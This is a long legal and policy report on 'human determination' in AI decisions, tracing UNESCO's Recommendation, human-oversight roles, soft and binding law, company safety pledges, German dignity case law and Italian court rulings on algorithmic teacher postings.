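# Human determination as a legal principle for AI: from a general commitment to enforceable duties

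## What does "human determination" mean?

Human determination is the principle that people, not AI systems, make the final decision in grave matters, decide whether to hand decisions to AI, and stay responsible for the result. Its best-known statement is in the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted at its General Conference on 23 November 2021. Parts of the idea also appear in data protection law, AI statutes and weapons policy, often under names such as "human oversight" or "human in the loop", which do not all mean the same thing.

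Suppose a public office that pays housing benefit has bought a program that compares each claim with tax and address records and gives it a fraud score. The program flags a claim from a mother of two because the income on her form does not match her employer's records. An official opens the file and must decide whether to stop the payment, ask her for an explanation, or pay. If the official stops the payment and the mismatch turns out to be a clerical error, the office can pay her the arrears but cannot give her back a flat she has lost in the meantime.

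Under the rule in *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on software for allocating humanitarian aid, "the system may build a queue for human review", but it may not reject anyone by itself. *AllotNet* bases this rule on the consequences of errors. Technology can change the work quickly where a mistake means a wasted trip, but the change has to be slow where a mistake deprives someone of aid, and the final decision must stay with a person whom the applicant can ask "why?". The rule covers only refusals, so the machine still ranks applicants, using weights that people set.

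### The text of the Recommendation

The phrase "final human determination" appears once in the Recommendation, in paragraph 26, under the heading "Proportionality and Do No Harm". UNESCO's member states agreed there that it "should apply" to decisions whose impact is "irreversible or difficult to reverse" and to decisions of life and death, but they did not define it. In paragraph 29, on discrimination, they called for remedies against "biased algorithmic determination", which suggests that a determination is whatever settles a case and that software can make one too. On this reading, paragraph 26 allows software to score, sort and recommend, but a person has to make the decision that settles the case.

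The scope of the paragraph grew during drafting. In UNESCO's first draft, of September 2020, final human determination covered only life-and-death decisions, so it would not have applied to the housing claim. Under the adopted text the claimant has an argument, but not a certain one. She will say that an eviction cannot be undone, and the office will reply that money can always be paid back. The drafters set no threshold for "difficult to reverse", and they referred to decisions that "are understood" to have such an impact without specifying who must make that judgment.

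The first of the principle's three claims is that some decisions belong to people. This report uses "reserved decision" to mean a decision that the law requires a human being to take. The Recommendation has a stricter rule for medicine. Under paragraph 123(e), humans should always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, with AI systems assisting, however minor the condition. Governments have written similar rules for their own offices. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a review of 41 policy documents, quotes a Canadian directive for federal agencies under which, in matters of high or very high impact, "the final decision must be made by a human".

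The second claim concerns the decision to rely on AI, which comes before any individual case. According to paragraph 36, people may rely on AI systems because the systems are effective, yet "the decision to cede control in limited contexts" stays with human beings. The 2020 draft said that in some situations humans "would have to rely" on AI, which the adopted text changed to "would choose to rely". The change makes dependence on machines an act for which somebody can be asked to give reasons, rather than something that happens to people. Under paragraph 26, those reasons must show that the method is proportionate to a legitimate aim, does not violate human rights, suits the context and has a rigorous scientific basis. Under paragraph 57, public authorities should also assess whether adopting AI is appropriate before they consider which method to use.

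The text does not specify which humans make this choice. In the benefits office, it is presumably the director or the ministry above the office. The claimant has no say, only a weaker role that comes later. Under paragraph 38, people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to make submissions to a staff member who can review and correct it.

The third claim is about responsibility. Under paragraph 35, member states should make sure that they can always trace ethical and legal responsibility "to physical persons or to existing legal entities", at any stage of an AI system's life. Paragraph 36 adds that an AI system can never replace "ultimate human responsibility and accountability", and under paragraph 68 states should not give AI systems legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties and to be sued. Paragraphs 35 and 36 do not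 quite match, because a company is an existing legal entity but not a human being, so a state can satisfy paragraph 35 without any individual ever answering for anything. The word "existing" also rules out creating a new kind of legal person, a responsible machine, to take the blame.

Paragraph 36 ends with a sentence that was not in the 2020 draft. Under it, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems "as a rule". Paragraph 26 has no such qualifier, so the two are hard to reconcile. On the most charitable reading, the drafters were leaving room for cases like a car's emergency brake, where software must act before any driver could. People can still decide beforehand how the brake should behave, which satisfies the second claim, but nobody determines the individual event.

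### How the claims come apart

The same split can occur in a less extreme case than the emergency brake, such as the benefits office. Suppose the director sets the program to stop payments automatically whenever the fraud score passes 90, and no official sees those files. The second and third claims hold because a person chose to hand over control and the office still answers for every wrongful stop. But if losing housing benefit counts as difficult to reverse, the first claim fails. An organisation can sincerely say "we take full responsibility for our automated decisions" without telling the claimant whether a person decided her case.

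The second claim can fail on its own. Imagine that officials in a benefits office decide every case themselves, and that a routine update from the software company adds a fraud score to their screens. Nobody in the office asked for the score or discussed how much weight to give it. Within a few months, officials hardly ever approve payment in a case with a red flag beside it. They still make each decision and the office is still liable for it, but control has shifted without anyone deciding to give it up.

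Even when a person makes the decision, using a tool that the office chose deliberately, the law may leave the claimant with nobody to hold to account. The office can blame a fault in the software, and the software company can point to the official's signature. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of a variant that is worse for the official, in which people have "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". If an official has ninety seconds for each file and no access to the underlying records, naming that official as the responsible person satisfies the letter of paragraph 35 but does nothing for the claimant.

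So a legislature can enact one of the claims without the other two. For example, it can pass a rule on liability without reserving any decision for humans, or the reverse.

### Determination and oversight

Paragraphs 35 and 36 of the Recommendation are headed "Human oversight and determination", and later users of the text have tended to treat the two as a single idea. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which compares countries, combines them in one indicator, described as keeping decision-making human, "not just algorithmic". Other bodies have kept only oversight. On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted its first detailed resolution devoted solely to AI and human rights. The passages that the law professor Yuval Shany quotes in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law* call for "meaningful human oversight". Advisers to the European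 Commission used the same words the following month. According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), they want stronger oversight where a deployment is high-risk, highly autonomous or "difficult to reverse". UNESCO also uses that last condition, but as a trigger for a human decision rather than for stronger oversight.

Human oversight is one way to put human determination into practice, but it can also exist in a system where people determine nothing. Oversight means monitoring an AI system and being able to intervene, correct it or stop it. Gaube and colleagues define it as a deliberate activity aimed at reducing risk, and they judge its success by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. They divide it into at least three layers. In the benefits office, a supervisor might correct a wrong flag on the day it appears, an analyst might track the program's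 error rate over months and have it retrained, and a compliance officer might check that the office is meeting its legal obligations. The analyst could do excellent work without ever affecting the claim of the mother of two.

Writers usually describe the human roles with the metaphor of a loop, long used in the debate on autonomous weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that defined "human-in-the-loop weapons" as robots that deliver force only on a human command. The phrase has since entered US nuclear policy, which bars executive agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For civilian systems, the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists three roles, and AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points*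 defines them in plain terms.

A person in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. In the benefits office, no payment stops until an official signs off. A person on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can intervene. In this case, the program stops payments, and a supervisor at a dashboard can restore them. A person in command decides whether and how the system is used. In the benefits office, this person is the director who bought the program, limited it to housing claims, and can switch it off.

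In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the spatial metaphor with a more useful causal test, which is whether a decision would still come out without the person. If it would not, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If it would, the person is on the loop and works as a switch that someone could throw. The test distinguishes arrangements that look alike on paper. If the program drafts a letter stopping the benefit and an official has two days to object before it goes out, many managers would call that human approval. On Baum and Laux's account it is a switch, because the letter still goes out if the official is ill that week. They point out that an older scale of automation puts "runs if the human approves" and "runs unless the human vetoes" on neighbouring steps, as if the second were only slightly more automatic, even though the person's causal role has changed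 in kind.

An official who clicks "approve" on every flag is in the loop by this definition, but this report calls that nominal review, meaning human sign-off with no real effect on the outcome. Because approval can be this empty, Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared overseer on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory approver in it. They are probably right if protection is measured by the number of wrongful stops. But paragraph 26 also calls for a person to settle the claims, and even when an excellent overseer is monitoring the system, nobody has settled the claims she lets pass.

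These roles only partly match the three claims. Reserved decisions need a human in the loop, and the choice to cede control belongs to a human in command. Responsibility does not require a human in the loop, since a company can owe compensation for a decision that none of its employees saw.

### The link to human dignity

If a good overseer prevents as many errors as a good decision-maker, why insist on the decision-maker? The Recommendation's answer rests on dignity. In paragraph 13, UNESCO's member states declared the "inviolable and inherent dignity of every human" to be the foundation of human rights and tied dignity to the equal and intrinsic worth of each individual. Paragraph 15 adds that people who deal with AI systems "should never be objectified". Under paragraph 10, values such as dignity come first, and principles such as human determination spell them out in more usable form.

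The reader has to supply the step from there to a human decision, because no paragraph contains the argument that a person is treated as an object when a machine rejects her claim and nobody has considered her. That is a natural reading, and later writers have made the connection explicit. *Normative Principles for the Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives from dignity both limits on what people may delegate to algorithms and domains reserved for human agency. The argument has a weakness, because an official who spends four seconds on a file also shows the claimant little respect. Dignity therefore supports requiring real attention at least as strongly as it supports requiring a human presence.

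### Developers, deployers and the force of law

The law has different names for the parties involved in flagging the claimant's file. The developer, here the software company, builds an AI system or puts it on the market. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, uses the word "provider", which according to Baum and Laux's summary also covers an organisation that has a system developed for it and then puts it into service. The deployer, here the benefits office, uses the system under its own authority. The official is neither a developer nor a deployer. An office that commissions its own fraud program can be both.

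UNESCO's Recommendation uses neither term and refers instead to "AI actors", a group that includes researchers, programmers, end-users, companies and public bodies. Under paragraph 42, these actors should bear responsibility for decisions based on an AI system according to their role in its life cycle. The principle is sensible, but it does not settle whether the company or the office owes the claimant anything.

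She could not sue under the Recommendation in any case, because it is soft law, a text that states or companies endorse but that no court can enforce as such. All 193 member states adopted it, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) records 102 of them at the negotiating sessions in April and June of that year, with the United States attending as a non-member observer. Yet the opening articles recommend only that states apply it "on a voluntary basis", and it binds no company. The guidelines from which the European Commission took its three human roles are also soft law. The Commission called them non-binding and noted that they create no new legal obligations.

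Binding law creates duties that a court or a regulator can enforce. It may be a treaty, which binds the states that join it, or a statute, which can bind companies and public offices directly. Avbelj, in *Human Rights Protection in Algorithmic Society*, gives an example of each: the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first legally binding international agreement on the subject, and the AI Act. The AI Act could cover the benefits office. *AllotNet* notes that the Act classes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk and requires effective human "oversight" of them, which is again the statutory term.

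## Why do statements of principle fail to bind developers and deployers?

UNESCO's principle supports the claimant in the benefits office but gives her no claim she can take to court. Calling the principle "soft law" describes this result without explaining it. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) helps to explain it by rating international rules on three scales. Obligation is how far an actor is legally bound, so that others can judge its conduct by the procedures and arguments of law. Precision is how clearly a rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts and agencies, have to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes.

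A rule can score high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but its parties gave almost no authority to anyone else. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security in Europe, is moderately precise and explicitly non-binding.

A vague rule can still bind if courts interpret it. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade", a phrase that could cover almost any contract, and American courts have turned it into a detailed body of law. Most international norms have no such court. Abbott and colleagues observe that the actors a vague international norm is supposed to restrain usually interpret it themselves. If the benefits office may decide what "difficult to reverse" means, it will probably decide that stopping a payment is easy to reverse.

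### The seven parts of an enforceable duty

The three scales work well for comparing treaties, but a claimant has to ask narrower questions. Under obligation, she asks who is bound. Under precision, she asks when the duty applies, what it requires, and how well the duty-holder must perform it. Under delegation, she asks who enforces it. She must also ask how to prove a breach and what she can obtain for it. Abbott and colleagues touch on these last two questions when they discuss monitoring by international bodies and the reparation that one state owes another. Both matter more to the claimant, because she gains nothing from a duty if she cannot show that the office broke it, or if the breach entitles her to nothing.

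How well a duty must be performed is easy to overlook and hard to specify. Abbott and colleagues point out that a precise rule can constrain less than a loose one. If drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour take "drive slowly" to mean 40, they will go slower under that instruction than under a limit of 55. Similarly, a rule that officials must spend at least two minutes on each file could reduce the attention claimants get if officials now spend ten.

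The table applies the seven questions to UNESCO's sentence on "final human determination" in paragraph 26.

| Part of the duty | What a drafter has to settle | What paragraph 26 supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The company, office or official that must act | No one |
| When | The decisions that trigger the duty | Life-and-death decisions and those "difficult to reverse", with no threshold |
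| To do what | The act required or forbidden | "Final human determination", undefined |
| How well | The information, time, skill and authority the person must have | Nothing |
| How it is proved | The records to keep, and who must produce them | Nothing |
| Who enforces it | A court or regulator with power to rule | No one |
| What the injured person can obtain | A fresh decision, arrears, compensation | Nothing |

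Paragraph 26 has a trigger and an act, both loose, and lacks the other five parts. A rule can sometimes bind without naming an actor. Under the treaty on diplomatic relations, a mission's archives "shall be inviolable". That sentence names no actor, but Abbott and colleagues use it as their example of a hard rule. It works because the whole treaty binds every state that joined it, whereas UNESCO's text binds none of its member states.

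Other paragraphs of the Recommendation fill some of the gaps, for example by calling for a staff member who can review a decision. But these paragraphs are recommendations too, so together they describe the duty more fully without making it binding.

### A UN resolution

The Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 on AI, sponsored by thirteen states from four UN regions, without a vote. According to Shany's account for the Institute for Ethics in AI, the resolution has a long preamble, which gives its reasons, and 23 operative paragraphs, which contain its requests. The passages he quotes on keeping human dignity and agency "central", and on "meaningful human oversight", are in the preamble. In the operative paragraphs, the Council calls on states to consider human rights when they develop their own AI rules and to take appropriate measures against harmful effects, with allowance for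 national contexts and capacities.

The resolution does little better than paragraph 26 on the seven questions. It is addressed to states, but the Council has no power to make law for states, let alone for a software company. The obligation scale of Abbott and colleagues ranks norms from a body without law-making authority just above texts whose drafters expressly deny any intent to be bound. No state asked for a vote, perhaps because none was taking on a legal duty.

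Civil society criticism has mostly concerned the resolution's content. ISHR's *HRC63* (2026) includes a joint statement in which organisations welcomed the resolution's recognition of economic, social and environmental effects, but regretted that it did too little on surveillance and freedom of assembly. Those may be real omissions, but listing more harms would not have given the resolution more legal force. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, came closer to identifying what was missing when the session opened. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that he asked governments to agree on "red lines" and to establish independent verification of AI safety. A red line would define when a duty applies, and verification would help to prove a breach.

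### A treaty that binds states

The states that drafted the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence intended to create law. Article 7 requires each party to "adopt or maintain measures" to respect human dignity and individual autonomy throughout the life cycle of AI systems. But it does not specify the measures, and a state could plausibly meet the requirement with a data protection law it already has.

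Article 3 weakens the treaty as it applies to developers. States must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, which would cover the benefits office. For all other private companies, each state must "address" the risks, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it declares its choice to the Council of Europe. According to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted by Access Now, there were calls during the negotiations to avoid "double standards for public/private sector", but the final text allows them. The parties also do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence.

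The convention does better on proof and remedy. States must provide accessible remedies for human rights violations and ensure people get enough information to contest a decision. They must also report to a conference of the parties. But states settle disputes over the treaty's meaning by negotiation or other peaceful means, and the claimant cannot complain to the conference. She depends on her own legislature to turn Article 7 into a duty on a named body, or on a national court willing to apply such a general article directly.

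Abbott and colleagues classed an earlier Council of Europe treaty, the framework convention on national minorities, as high in obligation but low in precision and delegation. The AI convention would look much the same once in force. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. By mid-2026 it had at least seventeen signatories, among them the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, but still appeared to be short of the five ratifications. A signature alone would not give the claimant any of the protections above.

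The gap between states and companies predates AI because human rights law developed as a set of duties on states. In *Big Tech Companies’ Obligations under International Human Rights Law*, Shany (2025) examines three attempts to extend that law to large technology companies, treating each as a response to a "problem of fit". Having companies make the promise themselves would seem to be the easiest way around this problem.

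### Promises by companies

Several of the largest developers signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by the French president. The text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is more specific in places than UNESCO's. Developers of frontier (the most capable) models commit to build mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. They also commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks.

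Even who signed the declaration is uncertain. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's list has nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. The extra states probably appear because the declaration stayed open to new signatories (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, 2026). The text has no procedure for joining or leaving. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

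Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company can therefore refuse an outside test it judges inappropriate without breaking its promise. All signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". This promise has an effect only when an authority has recognised a standard that is otherwise voluntary. If the standard is already law, the promise adds little, and if no authority has set or recognised one, there is nothing to comply with.

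On remedies, the governments "recognize the need" for legal frameworks to clarify responsibility for "large-scale damages", which would not include the loss of one family's flat. The declaration does not mention human dignity or require a person to make any decision. Its shutdown commitment comes closest to human determination, but a shutdown mechanism does not help a claimant whose case an AI system has already decided. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

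A company acting alone can make a much more precise commitment. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, committing to pause the scaling of its models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. The commitment concerned the second claim of human determination, the choice to go ahead with a system at all. It specified who had to do what, and when, so it was more precise than anything in Resolution 63/15. But Anthropic also wrote the tests, judged the results and kept the power to amend the policy. In February 2026 it dropped the unilateral commitment to pause.

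Nobody outside Anthropic had a legal right to stop it from changing its policy. Most arms control treaties, according to Abbott and colleagues, let a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. This condition is weak because the state judges for itself whether it is met, but the state must at least invoke it. Anthropic did not have to meet even a condition like this. Consumer protection law can sometimes apply to a company that misdescribes what it is doing, but a company that openly changes its policy is not deceiving anyone about the new one.

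Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one developer would achieve little while its competitors carried on. That may well be right, but it is also a good argument for a duty that binds all developers at once, which no company can impose on the others.

### Rights without machinery

Unlike the earlier texts, a national law can bind every developer and deployer in its territory, but it can still leave out most of the other parts of an enforceable duty. Two bills in the Philippine House of Representatives, House Bills 2827 and 3195, list five AI-related rights: to know, to a remedy, to protection from unsafe systems, to privacy, and to freedom from algorithmic discrimination. Ferrer and Tupaz (2026), in *From principles to practice*, support these commitments but call AI bills in general "rich in rights but poor in mechanisms". They fear that the Philippines will add another law to what they see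 as its long tradition of well-written laws that go unenforced.

None of the five is a right to a human decision, although a court might interpret the right to a remedy as including one. A list of rights can also seem complete when it is not, because a bill can declare a right to a remedy without specifying who grants it, on what evidence, or whether it means money or a new decision.

Ferrer and Tupaz say that Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights failed to gain traction because they stated rights without settling how to enforce them. That explanation fits the Blueprint, a non-binding White House document from 2022, but not the Canadian bill, which included penalties and a commissioner and lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Enforcement provisions do not ensure that a bill passes, and they may give opponents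 more to object to.

Even so, a vague statute is more useful than an equally vague declaration. If the Philippine bills became law, a judge could in principle define their terms, as American judges did with the Sherman Act. Whether anyone brought a case would depend on who may sue, what suing costs, and whether the claimant can get the records.

### Mittelstadt's argument, and what has changed

In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the Oxford philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued that ethical principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and owe the patient loyalty. Their profession has a long history and settled norms. They have tested methods for turning principles into clinical decisions, and a doctor who fails can be sued or lose the licence to practise. By 2019, at least 84 initiatives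 had published ethical principles or similar guidance for AI, and many had converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt warned that such agreement could conceal disagreement, because people with opposed politics can all endorse "fairness" or "dignity".

In the housing case, the software company's customer is the office, and the company owes its shareholders a return. It has no relationship with the claimant comparable to a doctor's with a patient, and the texts above have not created one.

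Legal accountability has changed most since 2019. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2025) studied businesses that deploy AI they have procured rather than developed. ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights* says the group's report noted that states "are increasingly shifting from voluntary guidelines to binding legislation". The EU's AI Act is the best-known example. Mittelstadt's complaint about missing methods still applies more than the one about accountability. In November 2026 the signatories of the Paris Call were still promising to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models, which suggests that they did not think they had one. Professional norms have changed less than legal accountability but more than methods. The governments that signed promised safe channels for whistleblowers, including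 employees. Such channels protect people who speak up, but AI developers still have no professional licence that could be taken away.

His title is still logically correct, since principles *alone* guarantee nothing, but it leaves open whether they help produce laws that provide guarantees.

### The case for soft law

Defenders of soft law can point out that states choose it deliberately. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue that states, firms and activists often prefer softer arrangements because they have advantages. Where governments disagree about a norm and guard their sovereignty, a vague text may be the only one they can realistically agree on. A non-binding declaration can also change what people expect of each other and eventually become custom or a treaty.

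A non-binding text can also influence judges. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether municipal civil servants had a right to bargain collectively. The judges interpreted the European Convention on Human Rights in the light of other international texts, including treaty articles that Turkey had not accepted, and ruled against Turkey. They also confirmed that non-binding texts could guide them. A court could use paragraph 26 of UNESCO's text in the same way to decide what respect for private life requires of a benefits office. But the court would need jurisdiction over the office and a binding right to interpret, and UNESCO's text provides neither.

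The usual example of soft law becoming binding is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was aspirational and not very precise. Much of it later became binding in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which was adopted 18 years after the 1948 declaration and came into force ten years after that. Protection of the ozone layer moved faster, from a vague convention in 1985 to the detailed Montreal Protocol in 1987. But that convention was already a binding treaty, so it is a precedent for the Council of Europe's convention rather than for UNESCO's Recommendation. Soft law also does not always come first. France restricted the use of automated profiles in court decisions by statute in 1978, more than forty years before UNESCO's member states wrote paragraph 26.

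In AI law, the best way to test whether soft law shapes binding law is to trace a phrase from one to the other. The European Commission took its three human roles from an expert group's 2019 guidelines, which described a human in command as able to decide "not to use an AI system in a particular situation" or to override its decision. The EU's AI Act, adopted five years later, acknowledges the guidelines in its recitals. Article 14 of the Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use it, or to override its output. The defenders of soft law are right about this case, since the guidelines supplied both the concept and some of the wording.

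The legislators also made the developer responsible for building systems that allow such oversight, limited the duty to high-risk systems, and gave public authorities the power to investigate and fine. They kept a qualifier, "as appropriate and proportionate", much like the one in the Paris Call, but under the Act a regulator or a court can overrule the company's view of what is proportionate.

However, the phrase they adopted was about oversight, and no statute derives as clearly from "final human determination." On its own, Article 14 does not require a person to decide the claimant's case.

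## Can human dignity decide a case?

In some countries human dignity is binding law. Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, guarantees it, and judges can strike down a statute that violates it. The claimant in the benefits office may therefore be able to argue that a refusal by a machine violates her dignity, even if no statute reserves her case for a human being.

German judges assess such arguments with the object formula, under which the state may not turn a person into a "mere object" of its action. The formula resembles Immanuel Kant's rule that people should treat humanity "never simply as a means". Ulgen draws on this rule in *AI and the Crisis of the Self* for an account of dignity and AI. The word "simply" leaves room for some uses of people as a means. For example, a tax office uses one person's money to pay for another's housing, and few people think this denies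 the taxpayer's dignity.

The Federal Constitutional Court, which rules on whether German statutes comply with the Basic Law, applied the idea to data in 1969, when it reviewed a compulsory household survey that asked about holiday trips. The judges said that the state would violate dignity if it registered and catalogued someone's whole personality, as if taking stock of a thing, but they allowed the holiday questions. A fraud score that draws on tax and address records looks more like those questions than like a full catalogue, though an office that linked enough databases could eventually compile such a catalogue.

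### The hijacked aircraft

The best-known application of the formula began in January 2003, when an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He was confused and acting alone, and he landed without a fight. The German legislature passed the Aviation Security Act of 2005 with this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind. Section 14(3) allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone evidently meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop it. Six people challenged the section, arguing that they often flew and could be on board such an aircraft.

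The court declared the section void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* for two reasons. The first, which did not depend on dignity, was that the constitution did not let the federal legislature authorise the use of military weapons in disaster relief. The second was that the section violated the right to life, read together with dignity. The court reasoned that passengers and crew on a hijacked plane cannot escape or influence what happens to them. If the state kills them to save people on the ground, it uses their deaths as a means and treats them as objects, just as the hijackers do.

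The judges called the idea that passengers consent to this by boarding a "preposterous fiction". They also rejected the argument that the passengers would die anyway, because dignity does not depend on how long a person has left to live and nobody on the ground could be sure of the outcome. Organisations of pilots and cabin crew had told the court that a minister would largely be guessing, because messages from the cabin reach the ground through several unreliable links and the situation can change in seconds. The judges accepted that the state had a duty to protect the people on the ground, but only by constitutional means.

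The court treated the hijackers differently. Shooting down a plane with only attackers on board would not violate their dignity, because they could turn back at any time. Holding them to the consequences of their own choices treats them as people who make choices. (This did not save the section even for such cases, since the legislature had no power to enact it.)

The most important fact for human determination is that the statute already required a human decision. Only the defence minister, or a minister standing in, could give the order, and that minister would have been politically accountable for it. The court still found a violation. Dignity limited what the state could do to the passengers, whoever made the decision, but gave them no right to have a human make it. The judgment therefore does not support a general right to a human decision, which the judges did not consider. It does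 support the rule that if the constitution forbids a minister to bring about an outcome, the government cannot obtain that outcome by leaving the decision to software.

### Is dignity too vague?

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in *Dignity Is a Useless Concept* (2003), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, that medicine would lose nothing by dropping the word "dignity". In her view, appeals to dignity in medical ethics either restate clearer principles, such as respect for a person's autonomy, or are mere slogans.

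Christopher McCrudden's *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights* (2008) is harder for lawyers to dismiss because it examines how judges use the concept. He found a small shared core: every human being has intrinsic worth, others must respect it, and the state exists for the individual rather than the reverse. Beyond that core, courts in different countries disagreed about what dignity requires, and both sides of a dispute could invoke it. In 1995, for example, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that a mayor could ban "dwarf-tossing" shows because they violated human dignity. Manuel Wackenheim, who earned his living by being thrown in the shows, also appealed to dignity, which he said consisted in having a job.

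Zhao and Ren (2025), in *The Alignment of Values*, acknowledge that some people would exclude dignity because law needs certainty. They answer that dignity helps to define what it means to be human and opens a discussion about the limits of human authority. That may be true, but a judge needs more than a discussion to decide a claim.

A better reply is that courts make dignity specific one case at a time, as American judges did with "restraint of trade". The Federal Constitutional Court accepts that nobody can work out in advance everything dignity requires. Whether an act treats someone as an object depends on the situation. The 2006 judgment is still useful to lawyers because it distinguishes passengers from attackers on grounds that apply elsewhere: whether the person could influence what happened to her, whether the state sacrificed her for somebody else's benefit, and whether the state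 acted on facts it could not check.

For the benefits office, these questions produce a moderately strong argument. If the program stops the payment and nobody will read the claimant's explanation, she has no influence over the result, and the office is acting on a mismatch it has not checked. But she is alive, she can appeal, and the office can pay arrears. A court could well decide that dignity entitles her to a hearing without deciding that it entitles her to a human decision-maker from the start.

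Case law also takes years to build up, and a developer designing a product cannot wait for it. Legislators can make dignity specific in advance. According to Grozdanovski's *The ontological congruency in the EU’s data protection and data processing legislation*, the expert group that advised the European Commission on AI derived four ethical principles from dignity, and the drafters of the AI Act then converted principles into specific duties. On this account, courts apply the duties, and dignity explains why they exist.

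### The Italian teachers

Italy's Data Protection Code of 2003 already barred courts and public offices from judging a person's conduct solely on the basis of an automated profile. Italian judges worked out a broader rule in disputes over teachers' postings. In 2015 a school reform set off a mass recruitment of teachers, and the education ministry used an algorithm to decide where they would work. Some teachers were sent to provinces far from home although there were vacancies in the provinces they had asked for, and nobody could tell them why.

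The regional administrative court for Lazio sided with the teachers in 2018, objecting that the ministry had handed the whole exercise to an algorithm that was still unknown. Galetta and D'Ancona (2026) recount in *Italy* that the same court ruled in another case, in September 2019, that an algorithm can never provide the guarantees in Italy's general law on administrative procedure. Nicotra and Varone (2019) quote a version of the objection close to an argument from dignity: can the size and complexity of a procedure justify leaving it to an "entirely impersonal" mechanism that cannot assess individual cases?

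The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, was more favourable to automation. In judgment 2270 of April 2019 it accepted full automation for standardised procedures that rely on verifiable data and involve no discretion. It required human involvement before and after the decision. The authority had to select, test and update the algorithm, and a court had to be able to review every part of the process. The judges even accepted that a human might not assess the case until it reached court.

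The court went further in *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472*, the appeal from the 2018 ruling. It said that, in principle, algorithms could also be used for discretionary decisions, but it set three conditions drawn from European law: people must be able to know and understand the algorithm, it must not discriminate, and it must not be the sole basis of the decision. Under the last condition, which the court called "non-exclusivity", a human must contribute to the process and be able to check the automated decision, then confirm or reject it.

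The court based non-exclusivity on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The court did not discuss the article's exceptions, which include one for decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. It also did not say how much a human must contribute to a decision, a question that arose later in cases about the credit agency SCHUFA and about Uber's drivers.

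The teachers won because nobody could understand how the algorithm had allocated the posts. The court treated this as a sufficient defect by itself, so the outcome did not depend on non-exclusivity. The ministry had assumed that whatever the algorithm did was lawful. The judges also refused to let software companies plead confidentiality, reasoning that a firm that supplies tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. That part of the ruling would help the claimant in the benefits office at least as much as non-exclusivity would.

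Italian legislators have since written the condition into law. The Public Contracts Code of 2023 repeats it almost word for word for public tenders. Law 132 of 2025, the country's first general law on AI, allows public offices to use AI only to support a person who "remains solely responsible" for the decision. Read literally, that wording could leave officials with all the blame for the errors of a program they cannot examine.

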